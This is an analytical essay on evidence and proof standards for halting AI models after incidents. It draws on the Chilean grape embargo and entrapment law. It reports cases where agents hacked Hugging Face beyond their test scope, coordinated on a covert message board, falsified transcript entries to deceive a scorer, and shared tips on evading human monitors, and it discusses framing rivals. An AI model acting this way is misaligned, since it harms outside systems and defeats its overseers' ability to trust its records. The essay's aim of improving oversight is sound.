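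In July, Anthropic described three earlier incidents, which arose in tests built by an outside partner, as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The partner's prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. After a longer analysis, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the conduct partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, although it still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

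These findings come from cybersecurity tests, and models may behave differently in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can overstate the danger. But models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. On that evidence, the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is more reliable than the 21% figure.

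The failure should therefore count as evidence that Mythos 5 needs repair, and as a reason to stop running it unfiltered on the open internet until it is repaired. It is much weaker evidence for withdrawing Fable 5, which has classifiers that Anthropic says would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The evaluator is still responsible for letting the agents reach real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and the institute has since tightened its controls.

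Existing law wouldn't clearly settle such a case. Perez quotes wording on deceptive models from the US state reporting laws, which excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. UK AISI designed its test to elicit hacking ability and did not expect the deception, so that exclusion may not apply. But the wording covers models that deceive their own developer, whereas Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger.

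A rule that counts test failures also gives testers considerable power. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) names one testing company, Irregular, in connection with incidents at Google and Meta. Irregular's spokesperson said the Meta episode involved a test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Meta called it a misconfiguration. If one firm's mistake can produce incidents at several developers, a tester paid by a rival could produce one on purpose and call it a mistake. A rule that relies on test results should require the tester to keep the full configuration and the record of every run, so that others can trace a failure to its source.

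### The comparison with entrapment

Courts face a similar problem when an undercover officer persuades someone to commit a crime. In US federal law, a defendant can plead entrapment if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), agents spent over two years writing to a Nebraska farmer under invented names before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not shown that he was disposed to break that law before it first approached him. English courts look mainly at what the police did, and since the House of Lords' decision in *R v Looseley* (2001) they have asked whether officers did more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime.

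Under the English test, opening the internet looks like an ordinary opportunity, since many agents in commercial use have internet access. The faulty prompt is closer to inducement, because it led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had no legitimate way to succeed. Predisposition is easier to study in a model than in a person, because researchers can restart a model from the same point many times and change one fact at a time. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In a comparable experiment on another of the July incidents, Mythos 5 carried on until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

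The replays behind the 83% figure began partway through the record, after the agent had already met whatever obstacles pushed it towards GitHub. They are therefore better evidence of how ready it was to attack at that point than of its disposition at the start. Of its 43 runs from the start, 34 went as intended.

The comparison with entrapment fails because the two rules have different purposes. The entrapment defense protects people from unfair punishment, and a person who would offend only under extraordinary pressure poses little danger once the pressure stops. A halt is meant to prevent harm, and a developer may run the same model in millions of sessions, some of which will reproduce the pressure by accident or by design. A failure that took heavy inducement may therefore still justify a halt if enough people could apply the same inducement. A halt also makes the developer lose money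 for something the model did. Asking whether the model was predisposed does not excuse the developer, who trained it.

The entrapment defence also covers only inducement by the state. In US courts, a defendant whom a private person talked into a crime generally cannot use it, and the private person may be guilty too. Private provokers, such as a competitor's consultant, are the main threat to a halt rule, which could treat them in much the same way. The developer would have to repair any flaw the provocation exposed, and the consultant would have to answer for reporting 20,000 attempts as one.

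## Establishing what happened and whose system did it

To tell an accident from a set-up, an investigator needs to know the system's instructions, the safeguards in force and the number of attempts before the failure. Victims of an AI agent seldom have any of this information. They can see what the agent did to their computers, but its instructions and reasoning are on somebody else's computers.

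The table lists the main kinds of evidence. A log is a computer's automatic record of what happens on it. A transcript records one run of a model, including its instructions, written reasoning and actions.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who could alter it | What would expose the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | The victim | Its staff, or an intruder who got in far enough | Logs at other companies that don't match |
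| Developer's logs | The developer | Its staff, or an agent with administrator access | Copies held elsewhere, and the victim's logs |
| Transcripts | Whoever ran the model, often the developer | The same people, and sometimes the model | Actions in the transcript that had no effect elsewhere, or effects with no matching action |
| Account records | The company that provides the service | Its staff; a customer can also give false details or use a stolen account | Payment and network records |
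| Model outputs | Anyone who received them | Anyone with a copy | The provider's record of the session, if one exists |

Since any of these could be false, an investigator should compare records from parties that have no reason to protect one another. This is possible for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face because the victim, the developer and an outside team each published an account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report and the outside team's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) both appeared on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

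### Preserving the records

By the time it disclosed the intrusion, Hugging Face had closed the flaws the attacker used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys). A victim has to make these repairs quickly, but rebuilding a machine can erase the traces on it, so the security team should copy it first. Hugging Face did have a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

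Some of the evidence was on other companies' computers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later forensic timeline, which relied on the agents' logs in a code sandbox they had used. The agents had also stored files in a customer's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and OpenAI preserved those files before removing them from public view. Such companies are useful sources of evidence because they had no stake in the test.

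OpenAI also had to preserve its own evidence. The agents had improvised a message board inside an internal store of software packages, and OpenAI told the outside team that it had copied the board's contents on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down its work with the research model behind most of the attack and locked away the model's weights. This kept the most important evidence intact, but the outside team could not use the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody on the inquiry could replay parts of the attack the way Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.

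### Fixing the order of events

These dates come from the reports by OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they have to exploit flaws in existing software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of the software store, takes it offline and preserves its storage. |
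| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies find that their evidence matches. |
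| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The victim's timeline starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, before the compromise, and contains about 17,600 actions. That fits OpenAI's finding that agents began looking for test material on Hugging Face on 8 July. Anyone forging one record would have had to make it match the other, which was held by a company they didn't control.

The order of actions matters because a person who staged an incident would have had to act near the beginning. The transcripts OpenAI supplied gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the company said it could not restore in the time available. Wijk and colleagues estimated these times and identified the agent that set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July and the one that posted working Hugging Face credentials there on 10 July.

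The sequence also shows that OpenAI had warnings in June and early July. These warnings matter in judging whether OpenAI was careless, but an investigator working only from Hugging Face's logs could not have known about them.

### Identifying the model and the account

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder did but could not identify the model. It suggested in its disclosure that the model was either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download). In fact, an unreleased model running on OpenAI's own computers did most of the work. An authority acting on Hugging Face's best guess might have looked for a criminal customer or the publisher of an open-weight model.

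The link emerged almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had found the credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account, and Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same Organization 1 account.

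Each of these clues would have been weak alone. The agents had found some of the credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The password or key to the Organization 1 account had also been public, and a forger who knew the name of OpenAI's server could have planted it. But all three clues were very unlikely to occur together by coincidence, and OpenAI, unlike Hugging Face, could check the theory against OpenAI's own records.

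Wijk and colleagues also used those records to estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The distinction matters for the scope of any halt, and no outsider could have made it.

### Looking for a human instruction

Almost all the agents began with an ordinary ExploitGym task and instructions to use only one specified flaw. The outside team reports no prompt with instructions to attack Hugging Face. In the transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined in, mainly to help the others find a way to cheat the test.

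But agents took instructions from the message board as well as from the initial prompt. They gave one another work there, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that came, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. An agent might have obeyed a message from a person just as readily, in which case an insider could have staged an attack by posting on the board, without changing any prompt.

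Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random text messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is strong evidence that people were not running the board, but it does not rule out a single planted message. Even if all 100 had been traced to agents in the transcripts, up to about 3% of the roughly 63,000 text messages, or almost 1,900, could still have come from elsewhere. But the investigators had the board itself, so a planted order to attack Hugging Face would probably have been among the messages they searched, even if its author was missing from the transcripts.

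The choice of test also contributed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually facing an impossible task. Someone who knew this could have provoked the behaviour by choosing such tasks. The inquiry treats the faults as unintentional, which is plausible because they were in a published test that other people had written.

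### The terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, took no payment and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. None was directly about whether a person had arranged the attack, although one covered the prompts and instructions.

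The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that only watched or refused. On the last visit it added a second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first and came from a simpler search for use of the message board. The final collection of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack. The extra data also allowed the investigators to correct errors. Wijk and colleagues had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in a group project, but they discovered on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

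OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Investigators who depend on developers' invitations have a reason to soften their reports. These investigators stand by their findings, but they said they worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

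Even with unlimited access, the team could not have fully trusted the transcripts. Investigators usually worry that a person has altered the logs, but here the agents under investigation had falsified some of their own entries. They had studied how to do this because they believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples the team found were small, obvious tests, with the preparations visible in the same transcripts, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

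The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models under investigation, so they could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face had used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, for its own analysis because the commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack data. This had the unplanned advantage that the victim's reconstruction did not depend on the suspect's model. An outside inquiry could have a second developer's model repeat part of the analysis and then check where the results differ.

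### Testing rival explanations

The investigation most clearly corrected Hugging Face's account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' reading of Hugging Face's private data fits both theories. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that proved success, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. Investigators could learn this only from the agents' messages and reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have when it formed its theory.

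The same approach can test whether somebody staged the incident.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face invented the intrusion | OpenAI found its own agents' side of it | Almost nothing |
| An outsider imitated OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's transcripts contain the actions, with reasoning that leads up to them | A little activity by others, mixed in with the agents' |
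| An OpenAI employee ordered the attack | The prompts set ordinary test tasks, and the investigators traced nearly all the sampled messages to agents | A planted message that agents took for one of their own |
| Somebody at OpenAI chose conditions likely to cause trouble | The faulty tasks came from a published test | Whether anyone foresaw the result and wanted it |

The last two explanations are possible, but no published evidence supports either. OpenAI also had little to gain from faking an attack that led it to stop all training of the model involved. The evidence is strongest against fabrication and framing by an outsider, because it comes from two companies. It is weaker against staging by an insider, because OpenAI selected the relevant records. Whether an insider staged the attack would have mattered little to a regulator deciding in July whether to stop that research model, since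 the model had carried out the attack either way.

### Attribution from outside

Researchers can sometimes link an incident to a developer without access to its records. Transluce, an AI research firm, did so using public data, including pages saved by Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive through which agents had reached other sites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed hacking attempts, one much more cautiously than the other.

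On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that holds school statistics. Over 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of these tagged requests asked for combinations of data that matched a single question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. The question compares the ratio of school counsellors to victims of race-related bullying in four southern states. Anyone can add a tag and any developer could use the test, so neither clue identifies OpenAI by itself. An ordinary human attacker is unlikely, though, because the test question explains what the agents were doing. The Associated Press reports Transluce's conclusion as "agents appearing to originate from OpenAI".

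In the Canadian case, the archive captured 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The requests sought divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 contained an attack. "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI," Cable and colleagues write. They say only that the tactics were consistent with activity from the same period that they had already attributed to the company. They cite the use of the same archive, the aggressive collection of obscure information and the search for security weaknesses.

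This caution was right, because other companies' agents might behave in the same way, and the Canadian link would fail if Transluce's earlier attributions were wrong. The dates are some evidence against framing, however, because the requests came weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure made rogue agents front-page news. A forger trying to exploit that scandal would have had to anticipate it.

OpenAI could have settled the matter from its own logs. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that the company said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. In a similar case, OpenAI did accept responsibility and apologised after Australia's government said an OpenAI agent had breached a health statistics portal in June. The Australian prime minister complained that the company had taken too long to disclose the breach.

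Another outside investigation produced evidence of mixed quality. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki, where the agents were sharing tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which proves little because anyone can choose a name. The better evidence is that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site. Those visitors might only have been looking into the use of their company's name, but that wouldn't explain why the agents stopped. Common Dreams reports that OpenAI rejected the description of the activity as hacking and said it had not seen the researchers' report before publication.

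### Framing a competitor

Framing means planting clues that point to someone else's system. The best-known example in cybersecurity is Olympic Destroyer, malicious software that disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony in February 2018. It knocked out the official website, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Security researchers soon noticed resemblances to earlier attacks by groups linked to North Korea, China and Russia.

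The most convincing clue to who made Olympic Destroyer was forged to point to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, listing the tools its author used. In one component of Olympic Destroyer, this record exactly matched one in earlier software by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the component's author had used newer tools than the record listed, and that somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus software. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included this one. Russia has denied involvement.

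The forgery failed because the planted clue contradicted something the forger had not thought to change. But researchers took weeks to discover this, and a manipulator who wants a halt may need the false evidence to hold up only until someone orders one.

Imitating another attacker is also getting easier. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, told IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that a sophisticated false trail used to require considerable expertise and resources, and that AI can help attackers copy another group's style, language and choice of infrastructure. Tim Chang of Thales, another security supplier, said in the same article that AI also helps defenders examine traffic. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but both effects are plausible, and neither man claimed to know which would be larger.

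The weakest evidence of whose system caused an AI incident is text that a model appears to have written, because people can imitate a model's style and, in some cases, its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from that model. An investigator whose test matches a suspicious text to a certain model therefore can't be sure that the model wrote it.

| Who wrote the text | Probability before the test | Chance the test says "match" | Probability after a match |
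|---|---|---|---|
| The accused developer's model | 50% | 95% | 83% |
| Another model, with no intent to imitate | 40% | 2% | 1% |
| Somebody imitating the accused's model | 10% | 90% | 16% |

The match makes an innocent mix-up very unlikely, but it barely changes the odds that the text is genuine rather than an imitation meant to frame someone. Those odds were 5 to 1 before the test and are about 5.3 to 1 after it. A more accurate test would have the same weakness, because a good imitation is designed to pass it. The investigator needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as the provider's record of the session.

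A manipulator can also use the rival's real model instead of imitating it, through an ordinary account and perhaps with a stolen identity. The output is then genuine and will match the developer's log. Only the instructions given to the model and the account records would show that a person arranged the result.

### Access to the accused developer's records

In all these cases the accused developer has the best evidence. Hugging Face could not name the model, and Transluce could not be sure about the Canadian site. A guilty developer can delay releasing its evidence, release only part of it, or withhold it. Common Dreams, citing a Reuters report, says that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look more closely at incidents like the one on the German wiki but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. The imbalance can also hurt an innocent developer, because an accuser can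 claim that the logs that would clear it were doctored.

Tamper-evident logs would help investigators detect changes made to records after the event. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the developer also sends the latest hash to an outside body every hour, it cannot secretly rebuild the chain later. This method would not have exposed the false entries in the OpenAI transcripts, because the agents falsified them as the system wrote them, and the chain would have preserved the false versions. To detect that kind of falsification, a developer also needs a second record, such as a log of network traffic, on a machine the agents cannot reach.

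Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer before anything goes wrong. Dario Amodei proposed them in September 2026, and according to Perez, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. In June, OpenAI staff saw signs of the message board, but the company's incident response leaders didn't grasp its importance. Evaluators who already knew the systems might have recognised it, and they would also know which records to ask for. But they might come to identify with their hosts, and if the company can end the arrangement, they face the same pressure that Wijk and colleagues acknowledged. They also can't help investigate a developer that refuses to admit them.

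A duty to preserve records would stop a developer from deleting them routinely or on purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose one after a serious incident, but that may be too late. In July the agents worked in short-lived sandboxes, some records disappeared when the sandboxes restarted, and OpenAI didn't know for days that it had anything to preserve. A duty that applied to all runs would fix this but cost more, and it would raise serious privacy objections for customers' conversations. A rule could start with internal tests run with the safeguards off, where these objections are much weaker and where the 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and the UK institute began.

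None of these measures gives an outsider the right to inspect the evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. Perez goes further and proposes that supervising authorities and independent evaluators should have enforceable access to the evidence on which a stop must rest. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have decided alone that the outside inquiry would skip the agents' earlier activity in May. US aviation offers a model. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence, and it accepts technical help from aircraft makers but writes its own conclusions.

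Enforceable access is the strongest remedy, but it depends on the preservation duty and the tamper-evident logs, because access is of little use if the records are missing or altered. It could also tempt a rival to make a false claim just to get a competitor's files opened, so the records should go to the investigator and never to the claimant. The investigator should have access to the claimant's records too, especially when the claimant ran a downloadable model on a private computer.

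## How much proof to require, and how fast to act

An authority deciding on a halt seldom has time to wait for the full records, which took weeks to emerge after the attack on Hugging Face. Without them, it can only estimate how likely it is that the danger continues. How likely that must be to justify a halt depends on how much harm would come from halting unnecessarily and how much from failing to halt a continuing danger.

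Call p the probability that a claim is genuine, meaning that it reveals a danger a halt would reduce. W is the cost of a wrongful halt, including lost sales, delayed research and harm to customers who relied on the system. M is the cost of missing a real danger, which is the harm a halt would have prevented minus the cost of the halt itself. An authority that halts expects to lose (1 − p)W, and one that doesn't halt expects to lose pM. Halting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which is the same as

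p > W/(W + M)

| Cost of missing a real danger (M) | Probability above which to halt |
|---|---|
| Equal to W | 50% |
| 3 times W | 25% |
| 9 times W | 10% |
| 99 times W | 1% |

The first row matches the usual standard in civil courts, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. A regulator who demanded that much proof before every halt would be treating a needless halt as equally bad as a missed disaster.

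M depends on both the size of the danger and how much of it a halt would prevent. If users can get the same dangerous help from another developer's model, stopping one model prevents little harm, so M is small and the threshold is high. Anthropic's retests of the Fable 5 jailbreak suggested that it was such a case.

### How claimants respond to the check

The threshold is hard to apply because the share of claims that are genuine depends partly on the authority. Suppose M is nine times W, so the threshold is 10%, and 20 of every 100 claims are genuine. The authority uses a lax check that passes 90% of genuine claims and 60% of false ones. A claim that passes has a 27% chance of being genuine, which is above the threshold, so the authority is right to halt.

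But a check that lets through 60% of false claims makes lying attractive, because a false claim is more likely to cause a halt. Suppose false claims rise from 80 to 380 while genuine ones stay at 20.

| | Lax check at first | Lax check, more false claims | Stricter check, same claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine share of claims | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Genuine claims that pass | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| False claims that pass | 48 | 228 | 114 |
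| Chance that a claim that passes is genuine | 27% | 7% | 14% |

If only 7% of the claims that pass this check are genuine, the authority should stop halting based on it. It would then ignore the 18 genuine claims along with the 228 false ones. False claimants could therefore disable a halt rule without meaning to, which would benefit any developer with a real incident to hide.

Only 30% of false claims pass the stricter check in the last column, which brings the figure back above the threshold. The table probably understates the benefit, because fewer people will make false claims when those claims are half as likely to succeed. If the number of false claims fell from 380 to 180, a claim that passed would have a 25% chance of being genuine.

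A strict check isn't enough if it also turns away honest people. If the stricter check passed only 60% of genuine claims, and genuine claims were still 5% of the total, a claim that passed would have a 9.5% chance of being genuine, slightly below the threshold. The authority should therefore look for evidence that is easy to supply if the event happened and hard to supply if it didn't, such as a session the developer can look up.

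A halt that is justified by the odds on a single claim can also be bad policy if it teaches other people that such claims work. One advantage of the FDA's decision not to recall Pepsi in 1993 was that it avoided teaching this. Four years earlier, the agency had responded very differently to a threat against Chilean fruit.

### The Chilean grape embargo of 1989

The most careful account of the case is *Food Tampering* (1990), by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. On 2 March 1989 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Santiago that he had put cyanide in fruit bound for the United States and Japan, to draw attention to the living conditions of Chilean workers. He didn't say which fruit or which ship. The next day US customs held all Chilean fruit, and the FDA had most of it released on 6 March after concluding that the call was a hoax.

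A second call came on 8 March according to GAO's chronology, or on 7 March according to the government's lawyers in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Days, Hunger and colleagues, 1995). The State Department thought this call was a hoax too, but the FDA decided to inspect 1 to 2% of all Chilean fruit. The *Almeria Star* reached Philadelphia on 11 March with about 365,000 crates. By the next day inspectors had checked about 1,200 of them and found three odd-looking grapes in one crate. The FDA's Philadelphia laboratory mashed two of the grapes together and measured 0.003 milligrams of cyanide, too little to make anyone ill.

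On 13 March the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, suspended all imports of Chilean fruit, asked shops to remove and destroy what they had, and told the public not to eat any. He lifted the suspension on 17 March, after agreeing an inspection plan with Chile, even though the FDA had learned of a third call that day. Inspectors never found any more cyanide.

How alarming the discovery was depends partly on how many crates inspectors had examined before they found the grapes. GAO gives the number as 1,200, but the FDA gives 12,000 in a retrospective. GAO also reports that the FDA inspected slightly more than 3% of the ship's fruit over four days, which is about 12,000 crates. So 12,000 is probably the final total, and 1,200 is the number examined when inspectors found the grapes.

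If only one crate on the ship had contained cyanide, the chance of finding it among the first 1,200 would have been about 1 in 300. Finding one bad crate in 1,200 suggested that there were about 300 on board, so Young had good reason to fear more. But if there were 300, the next 10,800 crates should have contained about nine, and the inspectors found none. The sample wasn't random, so these figures are rough, but within days the evidence suggested that the poisoning wasn't widespread. The remaining explanations were a remarkable coincidence, contamination after inspectors had picked out the crate, or a tip-off, which critics alleged but GAO found no evidence of.

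### The breadth and cost of the stop

The FDA stopped all Chilean fruit partly because the caller had been so vague. It could not confine the stop to grapes or to one ship, because the threat covered every kind of fruit and only a laboratory test that destroyed the fruit could prove it safe. Richard Eastes, an importer, complained to the Los Angeles Times (1989), "When we had the Tylenol scare they didn't ban all aspirin." A vague claim may therefore cause a broader halt than a precise one, which would reward a false claimant for giving investigators nothing to check.

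Estimates of the cost vary with who made them and what they counted.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US embassy in Santiago | Over $360 million | An early estimate of Chile's losses, about 1.2% of its GDP |
| Chilean Exporters Association | $333 million | Lost export revenue and extra costs |
| Government of Chile | $248.7 million | $207.3 million of relief spending, plus 20% for wider damage |
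| Growers, exporters and importers who sued | Over $210 million | Their own losses |

The embassy's figure comes from *¡Bomba de racimo!* (Harvey Valdés and Gallardo Riveros, 2024), a study of how Chilean magazines covered the crisis. Adding the amounts together would count some private losses twice, because Chile's relief spending repaid part of them. GAO did not verify the exporters' estimate and knew of no independent one.

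Chile's claim for damages allows a partial check of the loss estimates. According to the claim, fruit exports had been growing 16% a year and were $582.3 million in 1988, then fell to $552.6 million in 1989. Another year of that growth would have raised them to about $675 million, so the shortfall was about $123 million. The higher estimates must therefore rely heavily on other costs, such as interest and the destruction of fruit, or on a more optimistic forecast. The lasting damage seems to have been small, since Chile's fruit exports to the United States reached a record in 1990.

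### Whether the laboratory finding was sound

Chile disputed the finding in *Declaración del Reclamo* (Silva 1991), the claim its ambassador in Washington signed. A second FDA laboratory, in Cincinnati, found no cyanide in what remained of the sample or in the third grape. The ship had left Chile on 27 February, and 95 to 99% of the cyanide injected into a grape disappears within a day. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, calculated that the two grapes must have held more than 100 micrograms when the FDA first tested them, over 30 times what it measured. If so, the cyanide must have got into them only hours earlier, in American custody. Silva suspected an accident in the Philadelphia laboratory, which was adding cyanide to other samples that day to check its tests.

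Four outside chemists whom GAO hired to review the work all agreed that "a false positive reading is extremely unlikely". Two different kinds of test had detected cyanide. Four analysts had smelled it in this sample and in none of about 1,000 others, and a different analyst had prepared the test samples in another place. In some experiments, injected grapes still held cyanide after 21 days. The chemists considered earlier work from Davis and rejected its conclusion, but the Davis report that Silva cites dates from November 1990, two months after GAO published. Both sides had some stake in the outcome, because Davis did at least some of its research for the Chilean exporters, and GAO is part of the government that Chile held responsible.

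The negative result from Cincinnati is weaker evidence if the retest was likely to miss cyanide. The liquid seems to have turned acidic on the way there, which could have driven off any cyanide. Suppose the Philadelphia tests alone made it 90% likely that the grapes had contained cyanide. If the retest would miss cyanide 60% of the time, a negative result lowers that probability only to 84%. If it would miss cyanide 5% of the time, the probability falls to 31%. The laboratory could have made the second test much stronger by keeping an untouched half of each grape. Preserving a model's weights likewise allows stronger retests in an AI investigation.

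Even if GAO's chemists were right, they showed only that the grapes contained cyanide. An FBI spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S., Chileans Near Agreement on Fruit Safeguards*) that agents did not know where the tampering had occurred and might never find out. An appeals court in Valparaíso found that nobody had poisoned the grapes in Chile. Chile was still under Augusto Pinochet's military government, which had lost a plebiscite the year before, so there were many possible suspects. Harvey Valdés and Gallardo Riveros report that the interior minister blamed the Communist Party, while others believed that Washington had arranged the affair to put pressure on Pinochet, but nobody has proved either theory.

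### The growers' claim for damages

About 2,400 Chilean growers and exporters, a shipping line and several American importers sued the US government. They argued that the Philadelphia technicians had been negligent, mainly because they used up both grapes and left nothing for a second test. US law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve a policy judgment. A district court dismissed the case in 1992, and a divided panel of three appeals judges reversed that decision. In January 1995 the full appeals court dismissed the case again, seven to six.

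Stapleton (1995), writing for the majority in *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States*, reasoned that Young's decision, not the test, had caused the losses, and that deciding when evidence is good enough to act on is a policy judgment. He argued that an official who feared a huge damages claim would find it safest to wait for better data, which could do the public great harm. Judge Roth, writing for the six dissenters, replied that testing a grape for cyanide is a matter of science, and that the threat of liability would only make laboratories more careful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Because the government had asked the courts to dismiss the claim before trial, the judges assumed that the growers' account was true and never decided whether the grapes had contained cyanide.

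In their opinions, Stapleton worried that officials would act too late, and Roth that they would act on careless evidence. The result left an official free to act early but made the accused bear the whole loss from an error. An official in that position loses little from a wrongful halt and could face public fury over a missed danger, so he may order a halt at a probability below the threshold. One remedy would be to compensate the accused from public funds, without any finding of fault. The compensation should cover less than the full loss, or a struggling developer might welcome a false claim against itself.

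### Short halts that lapse unless someone confirms the claim

The threshold of proof can be much lower for a short halt than for a long one. GAO's comparison of the grape case with earlier threats shows that the FDA had tried short holds before.

| Case | Grounds | What the FDA or customs stopped | Length | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli oranges, 1978 | Mercury in the part of the shipment unloaded in Germany | The rest of the shipment | 4 days | No mercury in 77,000 oranges |
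| Sri Lankan tea, 1985 | A letter to the US embassy | All Sri Lankan tea | 4 months | No cyanide |
| Chilean fruit, 3 March 1989 | A telephone call | All Chilean fruit on arrival | 3 days | No cyanide |
| Chilean fruit, 13 March 1989 | Two calls and a positive test | All Chilean fruit, including fruit in shops | 5 days | No further cyanide |

The longest halt was based on some of the weakest evidence. The FDA had to develop a test for cyanide in tea, and it kept the ban until it was satisfied that the tea contained none. Under a rule that ends a halt unless investigators confirm the claim, the agency would have had to show that the tea contained cyanide to keep the ban.

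Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless 60-day halt would cost $600 million and the harm, M, is $5.4 billion. The threshold is 10%, so a claim with a 7% chance of being genuine doesn't justify the halt. A three-day halt would cost only $30 million. If the harm would arrive evenly over the 60 days, $270 million of it would come in the first three days and the threshold would still be 10%, so the authority should investigate while the system keeps running. But if a third of the harm, $1.8 billion, would come in the first three days, the threshold for a three-day halt falls to 1.6%, and the authority should halt the system at once.

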